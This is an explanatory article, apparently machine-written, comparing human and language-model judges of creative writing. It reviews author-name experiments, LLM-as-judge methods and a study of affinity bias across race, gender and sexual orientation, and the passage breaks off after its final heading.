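# Do people share language models' identity preferences when judging creative writing?

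## What is being compared when people and language models judge creative writing

Research on identity preferences examines whether judges' opinions of a story, poem or essay change with the race, gender or sexual orientation they connect with it. Some of these judges are now language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can both write and judge writing. Researchers can compare the preferences of people and models by having both read the same work, provided it is clear what each judge was reacting to.

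Suppose two groups of readers rate the same 200-word story, about a man who returns a library book forty years late, on a scale from 1 to 7. One group is told that the author is a Black woman, the other that the author is a white man. The simplest version of the test checks whether the average rating differs between the groups, and whether a language model's rating changes in the same direction when it is given the same two descriptions. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) used a similar design, but with human and AI authors instead of two demographic groups. Its 254 participants each read one of two vignettes of about 200 words, with an author line that credited a human, an author line that credited an AI, or no author line.

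### How a language model judges a story

A model judge receives a prompt containing the writing, some criteria and an answer format. It either rates a single text with a number, often using a written rubric, or chooses the best of two or more texts. FictionBench, a story-writing test in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), uses the second method. The model acts as an expert judge and ranks several stories written for the same task, listing their numbers from best to worst. The prompt includes considerations such as originality, coherence, plot and the avoidance of clichés.

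Asking judges to choose between two texts has become popular because a score such as 8/10 has no fixed meaning on its own. *UniCreative* (2026) points out that creative writing has no right answer to anchor the scale. A second text gives the judge something to compare against. The method can make a large difference. In *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, the assessment provider No More Marking reports on its own product. Models that marked pupils' texts one at a time made baffling errors, while models that picked the better of two texts agreed with 83% of 133,983 teacher decisions, about as often as teachers typically agree with each other.

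For questions about identity, though, making judges choose a winner can turn a slight preference into a lopsided count, because they must choose even when they are nearly indifferent. Unlike ratings, choices also can't show whether judges thought more of one group's work or less of the other's.

Factors unrelated to identity can distort judgments in both formats. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that some model judges favoured answers in a particular position, longer answers or possibly their own answers. Rubric scoring has a similar problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), some judges favoured the first score option on the list and others favoured the last. If an experiment always printed the Black author's story first, its results would partly reflect judges' preference for a position. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) therefore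 showed their model judges each pair of stories in both orders.

Model judges agree with people fairly often in one large test of creative writing, but less in other studies. Fein and colleagues tested models on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, where readers' votes had favoured one story in each pair. The best off-the-shelf model picked the favoured story 73% of the time, and models trained on such pairs reached 78%. In a blinded comparison of 30 pairs in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), human–model agreement was 63.3% on which text followed its instructions better, but only 40% on which was the better piece of creative writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), model and human scores for human-written stories had at least a modest rank correlation on only one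 of eleven subjective dimensions, elaboration. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), partly reconciles these results by reporting that model judges agree well with people when ranking whole story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly on individual stories.

People and models often differ in taste even when identity plays no part, so if they favour different groups' stories, they may be responding to the stories rather than to identity.

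### Where model judges work

Developers use model judges to rank other models. *Rubric Curriculum RL* turns wins and losses between stories into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a strength γ<sub>i</sub> and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at γ<sub>i</sub> / (γ<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>j</sub>). Developers also use judges in training. In *POLARIS* (2026), a small model learns to write long stories, and its reward is the score a stronger model gives each attempt against a rubric. In such a set-up, a judge that scored stories linked to one group slightly higher could lead the writing model to produce more of them.

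The publishing industry has begun to try the same tools on people's work. The Bookseller reported that literary agents were wary of submissions software from the Berlin firm MyPoolitzer, which uses language-model technology to assess the quality of manuscripts. Publishers Weekly described a rival AI product from the software firm Trilogy that scores each unsolicited manuscript out of 100, so that editors know which to look at first. Duotrope's *AI Policies* exclude from its directory for writers any publisher or agent that uses AI to help make editorial decisions.

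Some universities also use AI to assess application essays. At Virginia Tech, one member of staff and one AI reviewer, built on a large language model, score each applicant's essays on a 12-point scale (*FAQs*, 2025). If their scores differ by more than two points, the university brings in a second person, and people make every admissions decision. The University of North Carolina also uses AI programs to produce data about application essays, Fortune (2025) reported. Not all machine grading uses this kind of language model. Texas officials distinguish the engine that scores pupils' written reading answers from generative AI. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reported that schools requested 64,489 rescorings of these answers in spring 2026.

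### Three ways to link a text to a group

Identity framing is any way of linking a text to a demographic group, and experimenters have three at their disposal.

- The prompt: a model writes a haiku about stars after an instruction to write with an inherent understanding of being Black.
- The author label: a line under a finished story states that a Black writer wrote it.
- The characters: the man with the overdue library book becomes a woman.

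The prompt method produces identity-prompted texts, whose wording differs from group to group. *Subtle Biases Need Subtler Measures* (Kumar, Yunusov and Emami, 2024), the study that introduced the comparison of people and models, used this method. Its judges saw the texts but not the identity instructions behind them. One haiku in the sample materials ends with "ink on ebony" and another with "asia's stars whisper". A judge who prefers the first may be responding to a hint of ethnicity, or may just like the image. The researchers also print three short poems about castles, written under white, Black and Asian prompts, in which they class the identity as imperceptible. A judge who prefers one of these poems is unlikely to be responding to the group named in its prompt.

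Changing a character's identity can also change the plot. *Marked Personas* (2023) asked a model for stories about people of different groups, and the plots differed along with the identities. The Asian woman was a hard-working computer scientist who had emigrated from China, the white man was an ordinary person with a dream, and the Black woman was a proud person facing prejudice. Carefully editing a single story does not always prevent this. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a man who writes about his pregnant wife. If the narrator becomes a woman with a husband, she has to be the pregnant one. Even changing only a name alters several things at once. *CineSubBench* (2026) lists gender cues, cultural associations and familiarity among them, and attributes the effects it measures to the substitution as a whole.

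The label effect is the change in a rating or choice when only the author label changes. Only this kind of comparison holds style, plot and length constant, because the text is unchanged. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached short statements about the author, such as "Black" or "White", to pairs of texts and asked models which text was better, then swapped the statements and asked again. If an otherwise consistent judge changes its verdict after the swap, nothing in the writing can explain the change.

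A label can still convey more than race or gender. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that when a label names a real AI model, a judge may be reacting to the name's reputation. An author's name can likewise suggest age, class or nationality. In *Penalizing Transparency?*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that names and photographs made too little impression on the people in their pilot, so they added pronouns and identity-related expertise to the author profiles. These additions made the identities easier to notice, but also gave readers other reasons to trust or distrust an author.

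One story is also not enough to judge a label's effect, because the effect can change size or direction from text to text. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), where the labels named AI models, Claude scored one text 0.77 higher when the label credited a rival, while Gemini scored another 0.28 lower under a rival's label. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average and make it seem that labels do nothing.

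### When a preference is a bias

A preference is what a judge picks or scores highly. Calling it a bias adds the claim that nothing relevant justifies it, and whether that claim holds depends on the study's design.

When a model writes texts under different identity prompts, unequal shares of "best" choices cannot be called unfair without a separate check on quality. Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs, a model writes a better story when prompted as a woman than when prompted as a man. A judge who picks the woman-prompted story in exactly those 60 pairs has a preference but no bias. Kumar and colleagues define the Affinity Bias Score as the standard deviation of the groups' shares of "best" choices, so this judge scores 0.1. A judge who splits the choices 50–50 scores zero, despite passing over at least ten better stories.

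Relevance can also justify a preference. An editor compiling an anthology of Black writers has good reason to consider who wrote a story. But if the task is to judge the writing and the two versions are word for word the same, neither quality nor relevance can justify preferring one. Marioriyad and colleagues apply this standard when they say that a faithful judge relies on the content alone.

Not every literary critic would accept that standard. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) reviews a long-running dispute between a tradition that holds authorship should be irrelevant to interpretation and reader-response theorists, who hold that readers always bring expectations to a text, including assumptions about its author. On the second view, someone who finds a first-person story about racism more powerful on learning that a Black woman wrote it has not necessarily made a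 mistake. This objection is much stronger when the question is what a story means to a reader than when it is which of two entries has the better prose, and most rubrics are closer to the second question.

### Mirroring, detection and uptake

"Do people share the models' preferences?" can mean three things. In mirroring, people and models independently judge the same material and prefer the same groups. In detection, people recognise that identity has slanted a text or a judgement. In uptake, people's own judgements move towards a model's preferences after exposure to those preferences.

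The answers to these questions can differ. If the model gives the library-book story 0.3 points more when its author line names a Black woman, and readers do too, the readers mirror the model. They may not notice this preference, and when asked what shaped their marks, they may talk about the ending and never mention the author. Showing these readers the model's marks would reveal little about uptake, because they already share its preference. A test of uptake needs readers who start with a different preference. If a group with no gap between the two authors develops a gap of 0.1 after seeing the model's marks, while a similar group that never saw them does not, the model has moved the first group a third of the way towards its own gap. This can happen even if those readers noticed the model's preference.

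Mirroring also comes in degrees. Haverals and Martin found that labels crediting a human or an AI pushed people and models in the same direction, but pushed the models further. On detection, the evidence from Kumar and colleagues is an informal observation, not a measurement. They report that many of their human judges found charts of their own preferences enlightening, which hints at preferences the judges had not noticed. Detection can also concern the stories themselves, since a word count can pick up a slant that readers miss. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) compares word-based measures of gender differences in machine-written children's stories with independent human judgements of what the stories emphasise.

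### Who sees which version

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one version, and the researcher compares groups of people. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several versions, and the researcher compares that person's judgments of them. This needs fewer people, because a harsh marker is harsh on every version. But a reader who sees a series of authors of different races soon guesses what the study is about.

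Participants who suspect a test of bias may deliberately give minority authors higher ratings. Cheong and colleagues saw this happen in a pilot, so they switched to showing each person one article by one author. The change required recruiting about 2,000 participants, but only 1.1% guessed the study's purpose.

Models are easier to test than people in one respect. Each new query starts without any memory of the last, so a model can judge the same text under every label without comparing the labels. This advantage is lost when both labels appear in one prompt, as they do when a model chooses between a "Black" and a "White" author's text. The model is then doing a different task from a person who sees only one author.

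### How closely judges agree

Before "people" can be compared with "models", it helps to know whether the people agree among themselves. Raw agreement misleads, because judges who pick at random will sometimes coincide. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for a fixed number of raters who sort items into categories, corrects for this:

κ = (P − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Here P is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all items, and P<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, given how often the raters use each category overall. Suppose three readers repeatedly pick the best of three stories, one for each of three racial groups. If each group's stories get a third of the picks, chance agreement is one third. If pairs of readers actually agree 60% of the time, kappa is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.4. Complete agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement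 below chance gives a negative value.

Measured agreement between readers of fiction varies widely. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), readers compared pairs of stories and judged which was more creative, which they would rather read and which had more natural names. Their agreement was 0.75 to 0.80 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement among the three readers in the study by Kumar and colleagues was close to zero.

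Two judges can share a preference even when kappa is near zero. If two readers each choose the woman's story in 60 of 100 pairs, but otherwise choose independently, they will agree on about 52 pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero, yet both readers favour women's stories by the same amount. Kappa measures agreement on particular texts, whereas mirroring concerns each group's overall share of choices or average mark. Judges can match on either one without matching on the other.

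## How readers rate stories and poems when the author's name changes

In 1968 the psychologist Philip Goldberg asked women to evaluate articles on linguistics, law, art history, education, dietetics and city planning. According to *Goldberg Revisited*, half of the women saw each article under the name John T. McKay and half saw it under Joan T. McKay. They judged the article's style, persuasiveness and depth, and the author's competence. John received higher ratings than Joan in all six fields. Other women had classed two of these fields, education and dietetics, as feminine occupations, according to *Judging a Book by Its Author's Gender* (Ivanski, 2019), a master's thesis that reviews the experiment and its successors.

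Those later studies had mixed results. *Goldberg Revisited* again found higher ratings under a man's name, and readers gave lower ratings to an author who used initials if they assumed the author was a woman. Of the other experiments in Ivanski's review, some found a bias only for articles on stereotypically male subjects, and some found none. Other facts about the author sometimes mattered. Women's articles got higher ratings when their authors had high status, and men gave an essay higher marks when they thought an attractive woman had written it.

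Swim, Borgida and colleagues (1989) pooled this research in *Joan McKay Versus John McKay*, a meta-analysis, which converts each study's result to a common scale and averages the results. Across 123 studies, the average difference between ratings of men and women was negligible, even when the researchers accounted for the readers' sex and the year of publication. But individual results varied more than chance would explain, so some of the studies probably did detect real preferences. Ivanski notes that a difference was more likely when readers knew little about the author except gender, which is the case when a story carries only a name.

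### Sixty poems with random names

Most of these experiments used professional or academic articles. For creative writing, the most detailed test of both race and gender is *Creativity Stereotypes and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2010). The psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed this technique in 1983 as a way to measure creativity by asking experts. Poets or poetry critics rate a set of poems, or artists rate a set of collages, and the panel's shared opinion is the measurement. *Trouble with Creativity* compares this to how experts award the Booker and Pulitzer prizes. The judges usually know nothing about the individual creators, though they may know something about the whole group, for example that all of them are schoolchildren.

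Kaufman and colleagues wanted to find out what stereotypes people in general hold, so they departed from the standard method by giving judges the authors' names and using students instead of experts. They downloaded 60 random poems from a poetry website and randomly gave each one a fictional author. The names came from lists, based on birth certificates, of the "whitest" and "Blackest" names for boys and girls and of "crossover" names that fell in neither group, with ten names of each kind. The poems were read with these names by 260 undergraduates and without names by another 195. Both groups rated each poem on a five-point scale for creativity, how well it was written and how much they enjoyed it.

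Each poem kept the same name throughout, so differences in the raw averages may come from the poems themselves. In the blind condition, where readers saw no names, the poems assigned to "Black women" averaged 3.81 for creativity and those assigned to "white women" averaged 3.56, a gap of 0.25 points. With names attached, the averages were 3.93 and 3.73, so the gap of 0.20 points doesn't show that readers favoured Black women.

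The way to isolate the effect of the names is to work out how much each set gained from them, and then subtract one gain from the other:

(named<sub>A</sub> − blind<sub>A</sub>) − (named<sub>B</sub> − blind<sub>B</sub>)

For Black and white women this gives (3.93 − 3.81) − (3.73 − 3.56), or −0.05. The names moved the ratings very slightly towards white women, the opposite of what the raw averages suggest. The same calculation is possible for every group, starting from these gains:

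| Names on the poems | Creativity | Writing ability | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.11 |
| Black women | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Crossover women | +0.08 | +0.13 | +0.15 |
| White men | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Black men | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Crossover men | +0.12 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

Ratings rose for every group on every measure. Readers may like a poem a little more when it has an author's name on it, or the students who received the named packet may have been more generous. Either way, the rise depends little on whose name it was.

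Kaufman and colleagues ran 33 tests, covering three measures in each of eleven overlapping categories, such as "white", "women" and "white women". Five were statistically significant, with gains of 0.14 to 0.17 points. White names and white women's names raised ratings of both creativity and writing ability, and women's names as a whole raised ratings of writing ability. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests because they expected to find no bias and wanted to make any bias easier to detect. On average, chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 33 tests. The five results are also not independent, because the ten poems under white women's names count towards all of them.

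These tests also don't directly measure bias between groups, because they compare each group's named poems with the same poems unnamed and never compare one group's gain with another's. White names raised creativity ratings by 0.15, which was significant, and Black names raised them by 0.12, which was not. The gains for White and Black names differ by only 0.03 for creativity, 0.03 for writing ability and 0.05 for enjoyment. Ratings rose slightly more with women's names than with men's, by 0.01 for creativity, 0.01 for writing ability and 0.03 for enjoyment.

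The researchers concluded that the students showed little evidence of bias and that any stereotypes about who writes creatively are "at most small". They were sceptical of the slight preference for white women, but noted that it fits earlier research in which people favoured women on tasks not seen as masculine. They also suggested that it might reflect real differences between men's and women's writing. Such differences can't explain the preference in this experiment, because the names were random and the poems under women's names were no more likely to be by women than the others.

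Students with the named packet saw all 60 names, including some chosen for being distinctively Black, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and marked the poems accordingly, as people did in the pilot by Cheong and colleagues. The paper describes no check for this. And because no poem appeared under two different names, the results can't show whether a name helps one poem and hurts another.

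### When the writing itself differs

Real authors' names are not assigned at random, so a gap in ratings between groups can come from the work as well as from the judging. In an earlier study by Kaufman, Baer and Gentile (2004), experts rated poems, stories and personal narratives by pupils from four ethnic groups without knowing who had written what. Kaufman and colleagues summarise the results as showing little or no difference in ratings by gender or ethnicity. If the same experts had then rated the work with the pupils' names attached and a gap had appeared, the names would have caused it.

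Kaufman and colleagues cite another study in which both men and women rated women's poems as more creative than men's, even though they didn't know the poets' gender. Girls also outscore boys in national writing tests in the United States. When a judge sees real names and gives women higher marks, a researcher can use the same subtraction as for the 60 poems to find how much of the gap comes from the names.

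Even when readers don't see an author's name, the writing style can hint at the author's gender. Researchers cited by Kaufman and colleagues identified writers' gender correctly 75% of the time from features such as hedge words and references to emotion, and computer programs reached 80%. If readers pick up some of the same cues, their blind ratings can still include a reaction to the author's presumed gender.

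### Fiction under men's and women's names

Experiments on fiction are rarer. In the only one Ivanski found, by Ciechanowicz (1983), 450 people each read one of three texts, including a story about a man trying to win back his wife's love. Readers of the story rated its author as more intelligent, credible, nice and sophisticated when the name was a woman's. When they had to guess the author's gender, most guessed a man. The ratings were of the author, so they don't show that anyone thought the story itself was better.

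In an undergraduate thesis, *The Perception of Literary Quality Differing as a Function of Authorial Gender*, Dean (2013) asked readers to rate the quality of a story excerpt in either a highly emotional version or a restrained one. They rated the emotional version higher under a woman's name, but the name made no difference to the restrained version. This resembles the older finding that men's names helped most on stereotypically male subjects. In both cases, authors did better when the text matched a stereotype about their gender.

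Ivanski ran two larger experiments and registered the hypotheses and analyses before looking at the data. In the first, students each read four passages of published fiction, 240 to 347 words long, two under men's names and two under women's, with a short biography for each name. Ivanski had tested the first names beforehand to check that they did not suggest anything besides gender, such as intelligence. Every passage appeared equally often with a man's and a woman's name, which avoids the problem with the 60 poems. Ivanski did not tell the students what the study was about and excluded anyone who guessed.

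None of the differences was statistically significant when the analysis compared only men's and women's names. On a five-point scale, readers rated the quality of the writing 3.52 on average under men's names and 3.51 under women's. The average rating for realistic characters was the same to two decimal places. Enjoyment averaged 3.15 under men's names and 3.05 under women's.

A second analysis, which also accounted for the readers' own gender, did find a significant preference for men's names in enjoyment ratings. The difference was almost entirely among men, who gave an average of 3.14 to passages under men's names and 2.86 to those under women's. Women gave 3.15 and 3.12. The thesis nevertheless describes the preference as shared by men and women. The effect it reports, 0.278 points, is the gap among men, who made up at most 50 of the 167 readers. Men also found the characters slightly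 more realistic under a man's name, and women found them slightly more realistic under a woman's.

Ivanski also reports a near-significant advantage for men's names in the total score, but part of that lead comes from readers noticing slightly more grammatical errors under men's names. One of the six questions asked whether readers had noticed such errors, and the published averages add up to the total only if noticing them raised the score.

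The second experiment told some readers that all the passages came from romance novels, and others that they came from literary fiction. Men had preferred passages under men's names in the first experiment, but this time they enjoyed passages more under women's names (3.26 against 3.01), though this difference could also be chance. Labeling ordinary passages as romance did not reliably lower their ratings, although the genre has a poor reputation even among people who read it. Passages scored 3.54 for being well written with the romance label and 3.59 with the literary one. Some participants remarked that the passages weren't very romantic.

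A lack of significant differences is weak evidence of no effect when a study is small, and both of Ivanski's experiments were smaller than planned. The first needed at least 272 readers and the second 210, but only 167 and 128 remained after Ivanski excluded people for failing comprehension questions or for other reasons. The published version, *Do We Judge Fiction by the Author's Gender?* (Ivanski, Humphries and colleagues, 2022), adds Bayesian analyses, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". In the first experiment, these favoured "no difference" in most cases, which is stronger support for no effect than a non-significant result alone.

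In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ivanski suggests that the bias women writers report may come from publishers, or that readers may be harsher when choosing a book by its cover or blurb than when judging a passage. Kapelner and Weinberg (2019), in *Do Readers Judge Books by Author Gender?*, tested something close to the second idea. They varied the genre and the author's gender (male, female or androgynous) and asked 2,544 people about buying the books. Author gender made no difference to how good people thought a book was, how much it interested them or how much they would pay. A later experiment in PLOS One also included the author's race. Its results suggest that a lack of reader interest does not explain how the industry treats women and Black authors, according to Quartz's *Do readers discriminate against books by women and Black authors?*

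Changing the protagonist's gender instead of the author's also has little effect. Bologna, Lundberg and Wilkens (2025), in *Causal Effect of Character Gender on Readers' Preferences*, gave 2,983 people two stories of about 500 words each, one about a hike and one about a coffee shop. The main character was Sam in the hike story and Alex in the other. One of them, chosen at random, was "she" and the other was "he". Readers picked the story they would continue reading. Men chose the hike 76% of the time when Sam was a woman and 75% when Sam was a man. Women chose it 77% of the time when Sam was a woman and 70% when Sam was a man, a difference of 6.2 percentage points before rounding (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 10.6).

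The women's preference for female protagonists may be slightly larger than that. The coffee-shop story printed in the paper's appendix leaves "he" in several places where the pronoun should change with the protagonist's gender. If participants read the same text, the version with a female Alex sometimes called her "he", which could have put readers off and made female protagonists look less popular than they were. The result also comes from only two stories, so it is weak evidence of how readers would react to a female detective or a male nurse.

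### Architects, painters and famous poets

People sometimes rate identical creative work differently depending on the creator's gender, though the clearest examples come from outside literature. Proudfoot, Kay and Koval (2015), in *A Gender Bias in the Attribution of Creativity*, argue that people link creativity with independence and daring, qualities they more often attribute to men. In one of their experiments, 169 adults looked at photographs of houses or fashion designs and read that the designer was a man or a woman. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the paper, the same houses scored 8.00 for creativity on a nine-point scale when the architect was described as a man and 7.41 when described as a woman. In fashion design, a field people associate with women, the man had no advantage.

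Another of their experiments used a manager's written plan for growing a business. The 125 participants rated men and women as equally creative when they read only the plan. When an extra sentence called the plan risky, they rated the man as more creative. The stereotype visibly affected ratings only when a sentence cued it, much as the woman's name mattered only for the emotional excerpt in Dean's study.

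The wording of the question may also affect ratings. In a preliminary survey for the paper, people associated "creative" ideas, but not "high-quality" ones, with thinking outside the box. Readers could therefore favor men when rating a story's originality but not when rating its prose. In the poetry experiment, however, poems with women's names were rated no lower than those with men's names on creativity or writing ability.

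Lebuda and Karwowski (2013) compared ratings of poetry, painting, music and science, varying whether the creator's name was male or female and common or unusual. According to the innovation consultancy SIT, the same scientific work scored much higher under any man's name than under a woman's. Participants rated the same painting most creative when it was signed with an unusual woman's name and least creative when it was signed with a common woman's name. Music was rated highest under an unusual man's name.

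Accounts of the poetry results differ. SIT reports that a poem scored highest under an unusual woman's name and lowest under a common man's, but Ivanski reports that female poets received ratings similar to men's, whether their names were common or unusual. These accounts can both be true, because one name will rank highest even when the differences are small. The study divided 119 people into five groups of about 24. With groups that small, two averages must differ by nearly 0.6 standard deviations to be significant by the usual test. The largest gains in the poetry experiment by Kaufman and colleagues were less than half that size.

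The rarity of some names may also have affected the ratings. In *Do unique names fit people for creative work?*, Bao, Lu and Luo (2023) found that people in China expected someone with an unusual name to be more creative. Their 127 participants estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely people with common and unusual names were to have various traits. Unusual names scored 18.6 points higher for creativity and 11.3 points lower for likability. Researchers who compare a common white name with a rare Black one could therefore mistake a reaction to rarity for a reaction to race. Kaufman and colleagues took their names from the extremes of the lists and did not match them for how common they were.

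Bar-Hillel, Maharshak and colleagues (2012), however, found in *A rose by any other name* that readers rated a poem more highly when its supposed author was a well-known poet. First names may have much less influence because readers can infer from a poet's reputation, but not from a first name, that other people have admired the writer's work.

### What a model would have to match

If a model rated creative writing as these readers did, an unknown author's gender would barely affect its ratings. Swapping a man's name for a woman's across a varied set of stories or poems should change the average rating by about a tenth of a point or less on a five-point scale. The direction of the change should also vary, since the small differences favoured women in the poetry experiment, men in Ivanski's first study and women in the second. A model that reliably added half a point for women would differ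 from these readers, even though some of the human results also favour women.

A model that shares readers' preferences should rate a house as more creative when the architect is a man, but show no such preference for clothes. It might also favour a woman's name on a very emotional story, although the only evidence for this is one undergraduate thesis. It should rate a poem higher under a famous poet's name. A model that ignored author labels altogether would match most of the results for unknown writers but miss these larger effects.

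There is much less human evidence on race to compare with a model's preferences. In the poetry experiment, poems under white names gained 0.03 to 0.05 points more than poems under Black names, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The book-buying experiment reported by Quartz also gives no reason to expect a large preference for white authors. None of these experiments varied the author's sexual orientation.

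If people do have a preference of 0.05 points, most studies would be too small to detect it. The students' average ratings in the poetry experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.77. With that much variation, a simple comparison between two groups of readers would need roughly 3,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

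## Stories written under identity prompts, judged by three people and three models

Unlike the experiments with authors' names, a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues varied sexual orientation and asked models to judge the same texts as human readers. It used identity prompts instead of author names. The three human judges and three models seemed to have similar preferences on race but different ones on gender and sexual orientation. The models, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Mixtral, have long been superseded, so their scores now matter less than the study's method, whose problems would affect a test of any model.

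### Twelve tasks, thirty themes and eight groups

The researchers wrote a collection of prompts called the Creativity-Oriented Generation Suite, or CoGS. Its 12 tasks are a very short story, a short poem, a haiku, a song, a blog post, an argument in dialogue, an interview script, a dance routine, a plan for a painting, a new game, a puzzle and a trivia question. Each task has 30 themes, such as freedom, drones, ghosts, rain and castles, for a total of 360 basic prompts.

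The models answered each basic prompt unchanged, then again for each of eight identity groups: white, Black and Asian for race; man, woman and non-binary for gender; straight and queer for sexual orientation. The identity versions added 2,880 prompts, for a total of 3,240. Each began with a statement such as "You possess an inherent comprehension of being black" and asked the model not to centre or emphasise that identity. The researchers wanted texts that differed between groups without being about the groups.

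Each model then judged texts by all three models, one identity axis at a time. For race, it was given a rubric and three texts on the same task and theme, one from each racial prompt. It had to pick the best text and explain why, with no ties allowed. There were 360 combinations of task and theme, so each judge made 360 choices per axis for each model's writing.

The rubrics varied by task. Poems were to have imagery, tone, a message, uniqueness and symbolism, while haikus were to follow the traditional structure and refer to a season. At least one rubric has an obvious mistake. For dance routines, the description of "flow and transitions" is about crafting questions that stimulate interest, which belongs to the interview task, so any judge who received it would have had to decide for themselves what the criterion meant.

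The overall scores also cover much more than creative writing in the usual sense, with a trivia question about the sun counting as much as a story about friendship.

### From choices to a single number

The Affinity Bias Score (ABS) summarises how unevenly a judge's choices fall across the groups on one axis:

ABS = √[ (1/n) × Σ (p<sub>i</sub> − p̄)² ]

Here n is the number of groups, p<sub>i</sub> is the share of "best" choices that went to group i, and p̄ is the average share, which is always 1/n. In the example from Kumar and colleagues, a judge gives 70% of its choices to texts written under the "man" prompt, 20% to "woman" and 10% to "non-binary". The average share is 0.333, so the differences from it are 0.367, −0.133 and −0.233. Their squares average 0.069, and the square root of that, about 0.262, is the judge's score. A judge with shares of 40%, 30% and 30% scores 0.047.

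With two groups, the formula reduces to the distance from an even split, so a judge who picks one group 65% of the time scores 0.15. The highest possible score is 0.5 with two groups and 0.471 with three.

Because the differences are squared, the score doesn't show which identity a judge prefers. If the 70% had gone to "woman" and the 20% to "man", the score would still be 0.262. Two judges also get the same score if one picks the queer-prompted story 65% of the time and the other picks the straight-prompted story 65% of the time, even though their preferences are opposite. Matching scores can therefore show that people's and models' preferences are equally strong, but not that they are the same.

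The researchers partly make up for this by also reporting each judge's favourite group. But with three groups, two judges can have the same favourite and the same score and still have different preferences. A judge whose shares are 62%, 19% and 19% scores about 0.20, and so does one whose shares are 48%, 47% and 5%, even though the second picks the first two groups about equally often and almost never picks the third.

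### The models' preferences across all tasks

These are the scores for all 12 tasks, with each judge's favourite group. An asterisk marks the results that the researchers found statistically significant.

| Axis | GPT-4 | LLaMA-2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.203* (white) | 0.133* (Black) | 0.082* (Black) |
| Gender | 0.171* (man) | 0.061 (woman) | 0.059 (non-binary) |
| Sexual orientation | 0.190* (straight) | 0.155* (queer) | 0.002 (straight) |

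The scores for sexual orientation imply that GPT-4 chose the straight-prompted text about 69% of the time, LLaMA-2 chose the queer-prompted text about 65% of the time, and Mixtral split its choices almost exactly evenly. For race, GPT-4's score implies that it chose the white-prompted text somewhere between 48% and 62% of the time, compared with 33% for a judge with no preference.

The models therefore had no single set of preferences for people to share. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 had opposite favourites on sexual orientation, with scores that differ by only 0.035. The researchers call each model's pattern its "bias fingerprint".

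Preferences also varied by task. Mixtral favoured Asian-prompted texts when judging haikus, a Japanese form. For very short stories, all three models in many cases chose the Black-prompted text at least as often as the white-prompted one, although GPT-4 strongly preferred white-prompted texts overall. The researchers suggest that stereotypes about which groups are good at what may explain this.

They also checked whether the results depended on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. On a sample of 500 problems, they reached the same conclusions at five settings from 0 to 1. Random variation in the models' answers is therefore unlikely to have produced the preferences, but factors that stayed the same at every setting, such as the wording or order of the texts, could still have done so.

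### A companion score for writing

The study's other measure, the Representative Bias Score (RBS), concerns what models write when the prompt doesn't mention identity. A separate program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers measure how far each identity-prompted text is from the text the same model wrote without an identity prompt. The RBS is the standard deviation of the groups' average distances, and the group with the smallest average distance is the model's most "normal" group.

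The closest groups were white, man and straight for GPT-4 and Mixtral, and Black, man and straight for LLaMA-2. Only LLaMA-2's differences were statistically significant, so the evidence for a white default is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The default may also depend on the subject. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) found that in stories about a nurse, Claude's usual character was a woman in a heterosexual relationship, almost always called Sarah.

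The identities a model defaults to when writing do not predict which ones it prefers as a judge. LLaMA-2's unprompted texts were closest to its "man" and "straight" texts, but as a judge it chose "woman" and "queer" texts more often. The characters a model tends to invent are therefore a poor guide to whether readers would share its judgements.

### Three people read very short stories

Three graduates in natural language processing, all with a strong background in linguistics, judged 50 randomly selected problems from the very-short-story task. The researchers compared the graduates' choices with the models' on the same problems.

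The people and models made similar choices on race. On sexual orientation, the people tended to choose stories written under straight prompts, while the models tended to choose those written under queer prompts. On gender, two of the three people leaned towards stories written under the "man" prompt, while the models strongly preferred those written under the "non-binary" prompt.

When GPT-4 and the human judges evaluated the same stories, their preferences on gender and sexual orientation were not similar. They look similar only if people's choices on stories are compared with GPT-4's choices across all 12 tasks, where it favoured "man" and "straight", as most of the human judges did. Any claim that people mirror a model therefore has to name the task as well as the model.

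Three stories printed in the paper illustrate the judges' choices. The people and all three models picked a Black-prompted story about life, in which Malik comes from a family of musicians, poets and storytellers, and his mother is a jazz singer. All three models, but not the people, picked a woman-prompted story in which Ada stands up for women's rights. The people and Mixtral picked an Asian-prompted story about Hiroshi, a knight, but GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 did not.

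A judge could make any of these choices for reasons unrelated to identity. They might pass over Ada's story because its message is too blunt, or choose Malik's because a house full of musicians is a promising setting.

### Why three people do not make one human preference

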